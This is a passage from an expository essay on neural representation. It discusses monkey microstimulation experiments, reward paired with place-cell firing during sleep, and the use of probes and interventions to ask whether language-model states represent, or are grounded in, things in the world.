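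The evidence suggests that the current did not simply move the monkey's eyes towards one of the lights. The positions of the lights varied widely between experiments and had no fixed relation to the direction of motion. The current also had little or no effect when the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons did not cover. In one case, stimulating two places only a quarter of a millimetre apart, where neurons preferred opposite directions, pushed the monkey's choices in opposite directions.

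In a later experiment, Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys answer whenever they were ready. Stimulating the neurons made the monkeys quicker to choose the neurons' preferred direction and slower to choose the other. The brain therefore seems to accumulate the neurons' activity as evidence and compare it with evidence for the other direction.

These experiments provide about as strong evidence as any in neuroscience that information is used and not merely present. They also let researchers cause errors deliberately. When the current makes a monkey report upward motion although the dots moved down, it is natural to say that its neurons misrepresented the dots. But the experiments don't settle whether the neurons represent the dots or their image on the retina, because the monkey kept its eyes still and the two always moved together.

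*Neural Representations Observed* argues that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations, which are therefore as real as neurons. That argument is convincing if a representation is a state whose information the animal uses. On Grush's definition, however, Newsome and colleagues manipulated a presentation rather than a representation, because the monkey was responding to the dots in front of it and not trying anything out. In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For*, Richmond thinks neuroscientists can do without a definition. In his view, calling something a representation helps them use the structure of one thing as a model of another. For example, researchers understand part of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships, by describing its movements in terms of the moon's. Richmond may well be right about how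 the notion helps scientists, but his account does not explain what makes the monkey's report an error.

Stimulation can also fail to reveal use. Cicmil and Krug describe a study of patients with electrodes over brain areas that respond to faces. Stimulation at two thirds of the sites caused face-related hallucinations or disrupted patients' naming of familiar faces. In another study, stimulating the main face area either had no effect or made patients see a simple spot of light. An electrode may be unable to reproduce the complicated patterns that such areas normally generate, so a lack of effect is weak evidence that the brain does not use those patterns.

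### Learning about a place while asleep

Researchers applying Grush's definition need a different kind of evidence, from activity that occurs while its target is absent. Place cells, the neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place, also fire spontaneously during sleep.

Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment that used this. While animals slept, researchers stimulated a nerve pathway that produces a feeling of reward when place cells fired spontaneously. When the animals woke and returned to the experimental environment, they headed for the places those cells corresponded to.

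The reward coincided with a cell's firing, not with being in a place, yet it changed how the animals behaved towards that place. A simple association does not seem to explain this. If the reward had only strengthened a link between the cell's firing and staying put, the animals would have had to reach the place by chance before the link made any difference. Instead they headed there from somewhere else, so they must have combined what they learned in their sleep with knowledge of where the place was. The cell's activity seems to have stood in for the place while the animals were learning.

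This experiment comes much closer than the monkeys' judgements of motion to meeting Grush's requirements, because the activity was off-line. But the researchers supplied the reward, so the experiment shows that an animal *can* use such activity, not that it ordinarily does. The animal also did not compare different actions, so the place cells, like the neurons that keep a direction available during a delay, are an example of off-line use without counterfactual use.

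Other findings suggest something closer to trying out actions. Baker and colleagues mention place-cell firing that some researchers interpret as imagined journeys through parts of a maze the animal has never visited. Baker and colleagues treat this firing as usable information because it could help the animal learn about a task it may face later. For the firing to meet Grush's original definition, researchers would have to show that an animal facing a choice imagines possible routes and picks one because of its imagined outcome. Interrupting the activity for the left-hand route should then change how often the animal chooses that route, without making it worse at running along it.

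### Probes and language models

Researchers who study artificial neural networks also use decoders, which they call probes. Baker and colleagues cite work on networks trained only to sort pictures into categories. A linear probe can recover an object's pose from the middle layers of such a network, but not from its input or output. An object's category doesn't depend on its pose, so recovering pose with a probe doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

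Researchers can answer this question more easily for a network than for a brain, because they can change any of the network's internal values and run the rest of it as usual. A language model, which is a network that produces text, may contain a state that correlates with a concept. According to Baker and colleagues, to show that the model uses this state as a representation of the concept, researchers must show that changing the state changes the model's output predictably. Researchers can also feed activity from one network into the later layers of another. If the second network still performs well, the activity carries information in a form that network can use.

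This does not settle what the state is about. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first circulated in 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how the internal states of language models, which are lists of numbers called vectors, could refer to anything in the world. They distinguish several relations that people call "grounding", which might link a state to sensory or motor states, other words, a body of knowledge, or an understanding that speakers share. In their view, the relevant one is referential grounding, which connects a state directly to things in the world.

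Their proposal resembles the theories of Dretske and Millikan. A state must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They argue that language models can meet both conditions without cameras or bodies. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding matters here but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

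An intervention can show that a state affects what a model writes, but both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions also concern things outside the model's current processing. Suppose changing one state makes a model write about cats instead of dogs. This shows that the model uses the state, but we would expect the same result whether the state was about the animals or only the words for them.
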